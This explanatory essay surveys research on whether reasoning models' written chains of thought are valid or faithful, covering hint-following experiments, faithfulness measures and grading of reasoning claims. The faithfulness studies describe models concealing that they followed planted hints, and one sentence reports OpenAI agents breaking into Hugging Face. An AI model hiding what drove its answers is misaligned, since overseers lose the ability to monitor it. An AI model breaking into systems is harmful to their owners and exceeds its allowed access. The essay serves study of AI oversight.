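Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that he doesn't expect a language model to describe its steps before giving a solution, because that is "a much harder task than just guessing the solution". He suspects that the tokens help the model retrieve something close to what it has seen in training. His premise is plausible for easy questions, but when a calculation is too long for a single pass through the network, writing down one simple step at a time is easier than guessing the result.

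### Traces that nobody can check

The difficulty of checking ordinary language is a reason to withhold judgement rather than evidence that the traces are wrong. Programs can check parts of a trace, such as its arithmetic or its claims about a puzzle. An experiment like Hao and colleagues' can test a trace's influence without establishing whether the trace is valid.

Kambhampati and colleagues have a stronger case when they criticise people for picking out familiar phrases. DeepSeek's researchers reported an "aha moment", in which R1 seemed to have a sudden insight. In their position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues object that the next pass through the network differs from the previous one only in having one more token as input. That is true, but the network computed "aha" from everything before it, so the word could mark a change that earlier lines had already caused. In experiments on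 mathematics, Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences expressing doubt or reversing a step were among the most influential. An individual "aha" might still be only a habit of style, which can be tested by removing it and letting the model continue.

Outsiders can't run that test on the leading companies' models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model behind a celebrated 2026 geometry proof "is reasoning like a human would", and said that the company had released its chain of thought. According to the magazine, the released text was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. A rewritten summary is poor evidence of what the original tokens contributed to the proof. The researchers the magazine interviewed agreed that negative results from small open models might not carry over to the newest systems.

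### What faithfulness studies test

Research on faithfulness began with language models rather than models trained on mazes. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added cues to prompts that shifted models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention the cues. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short or corrupted the written reasoning and found that answers often stayed the same. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models also frequently used a cue without mentioning it.

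Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven newer models, repeating and extending a 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues. They used difficult multiple-choice science questions that each model could usually answer, and planted a hint pointing to a wrong option. A simple hint gave the option directly, in data attached to the question. A complex hint made the model work it out, for example through modular arithmetic. The researchers measured

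concealed following = share of answers that follow the hint without mentioning it − share that choose the same option with no hint

With simple hints, this ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was close to zero for most models but 17 points for Qwen3.5-122B, which received a different type of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints, but its output nearly always mentioned this.

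This fits the idea that a model has to write down work it can't do silently. But the models may also have been less likely to follow a hint once they had to work it out, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Models also differ in how much they can do silently. Letting them write out steps made most of them much more accurate at multiplying long numbers, but it added at most 12 points to Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy.

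Dhoot and colleagues also tested successive versions of a larger Olmo model with simple hints. The share of followed hints that the model concealed rose after training on preferences between pairs of responses, but didn't change significantly after the outcome-based reinforcement learning that came next. So in this one model, the training stage that Kambhampati and colleagues worry about wasn't the one that made the traces less open.

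These studies compare a trace with what influenced the answer, not with the rules of the problem. If a hint points to the right option, a model could choose that option because of the hint and then write a valid derivation that never mentions the hint, which would make the trace valid but unfaithful.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look for a similar mismatch between individual steps. For each step, they identify the earlier steps that it logically needs, then measure how much the remaining steps still help to predict it. The measure of unfaithfulness is

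D₁ ÷ (D₁ + D₂)

where D₂ is the predictive information from the steps that are logically needed and D₁ is the additional information from the others. In the manatee problem, the number of organs per manatee is the number of ilea plus the number of salivary glands, 18 + 21. The number of manatees per marsh is also 21. If the model took its 21 from there, the written sum would still be valid, but the trace would misrepresent where the number came from.

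Liu and colleagues found that, on mathematics questions and questions requiring several facts, unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently linked to whether the answer was right, though it was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, just as it doesn't establish validity.

Nwadike and colleagues warn against setting too strict a standard for faithfulness. Citing Zaman and Srivastava, they note that a trace can help cause an answer without mentioning every influence on it. Levy and colleagues view tokens as stored state, and on that view too, a trace can drive correct reasoning without being a faithful explanation.

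The distinction matters because people read traces to oversee models. The evaluation group METR did so in August 2026 when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Kambhampati and colleagues think it is unwise to rely on traces for safety monitoring without better evidence, while Puduppully and colleagues accept that monitoring can still be useful when traces are imperfect.

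### When a claim of reasoning is earned

Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search in which intermediate results determine both the next step and when to stop. They treat imperfect faithfulness as something to measure and improve, and grade claims by the evidence behind them:

| Level | What researchers report | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accuracy of final answers | The model can do the task |
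| 1 | Accuracy, with traces that nobody has tested | Descriptions of the traces, such as their length |
| 2 | Accuracy, with a check on the steps | A claim about whether the written steps are valid |

Companies' announcements of new models mostly offer level 0 evidence. The maze and word-problem studies offer level 2 evidence, which can count against a model's traces as well as for them.

Because a valid trace may have no influence on the answer, Nwadike and colleagues also recommend changing steps that should matter and counting how often the answer changes as expected. In the manatee problem, an experimenter could change 18 ilea to 17 in one line of the trace and let the model continue. If the model relies on that line and calculates correctly, its answer will change from 14 to 4. An answer of 14 would suggest that the model went back to the problem for the number. That would count against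 the trace's faithfulness, even though a careful reasoner should notice and correct an error.

Their final measure averages a model's accuracy over several limits on the length of its trace, so models that solve easy problems with short traces score higher. A model that had memorised every answer would get a perfect score, so the measure is weak evidence of reasoning unless the test problems are new.

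In cognitive science, some researchers treat longer traces as a sign of greater mental effort, much like a person's slower response. But Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that two systems can behave alike while using different internal processes. A model may write more on harder visual puzzles, just as a person takes longer over them, but this doesn't show that both are doing the same thing.

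Shah and colleagues recommend comparisons between models, experiments that disrupt the proposed mechanism, and tests for which rival explanations predict different results. The maze studies show why the choice of test matters, since trace length seemed to measure search difficulty until researchers tried unfamiliar mazes.
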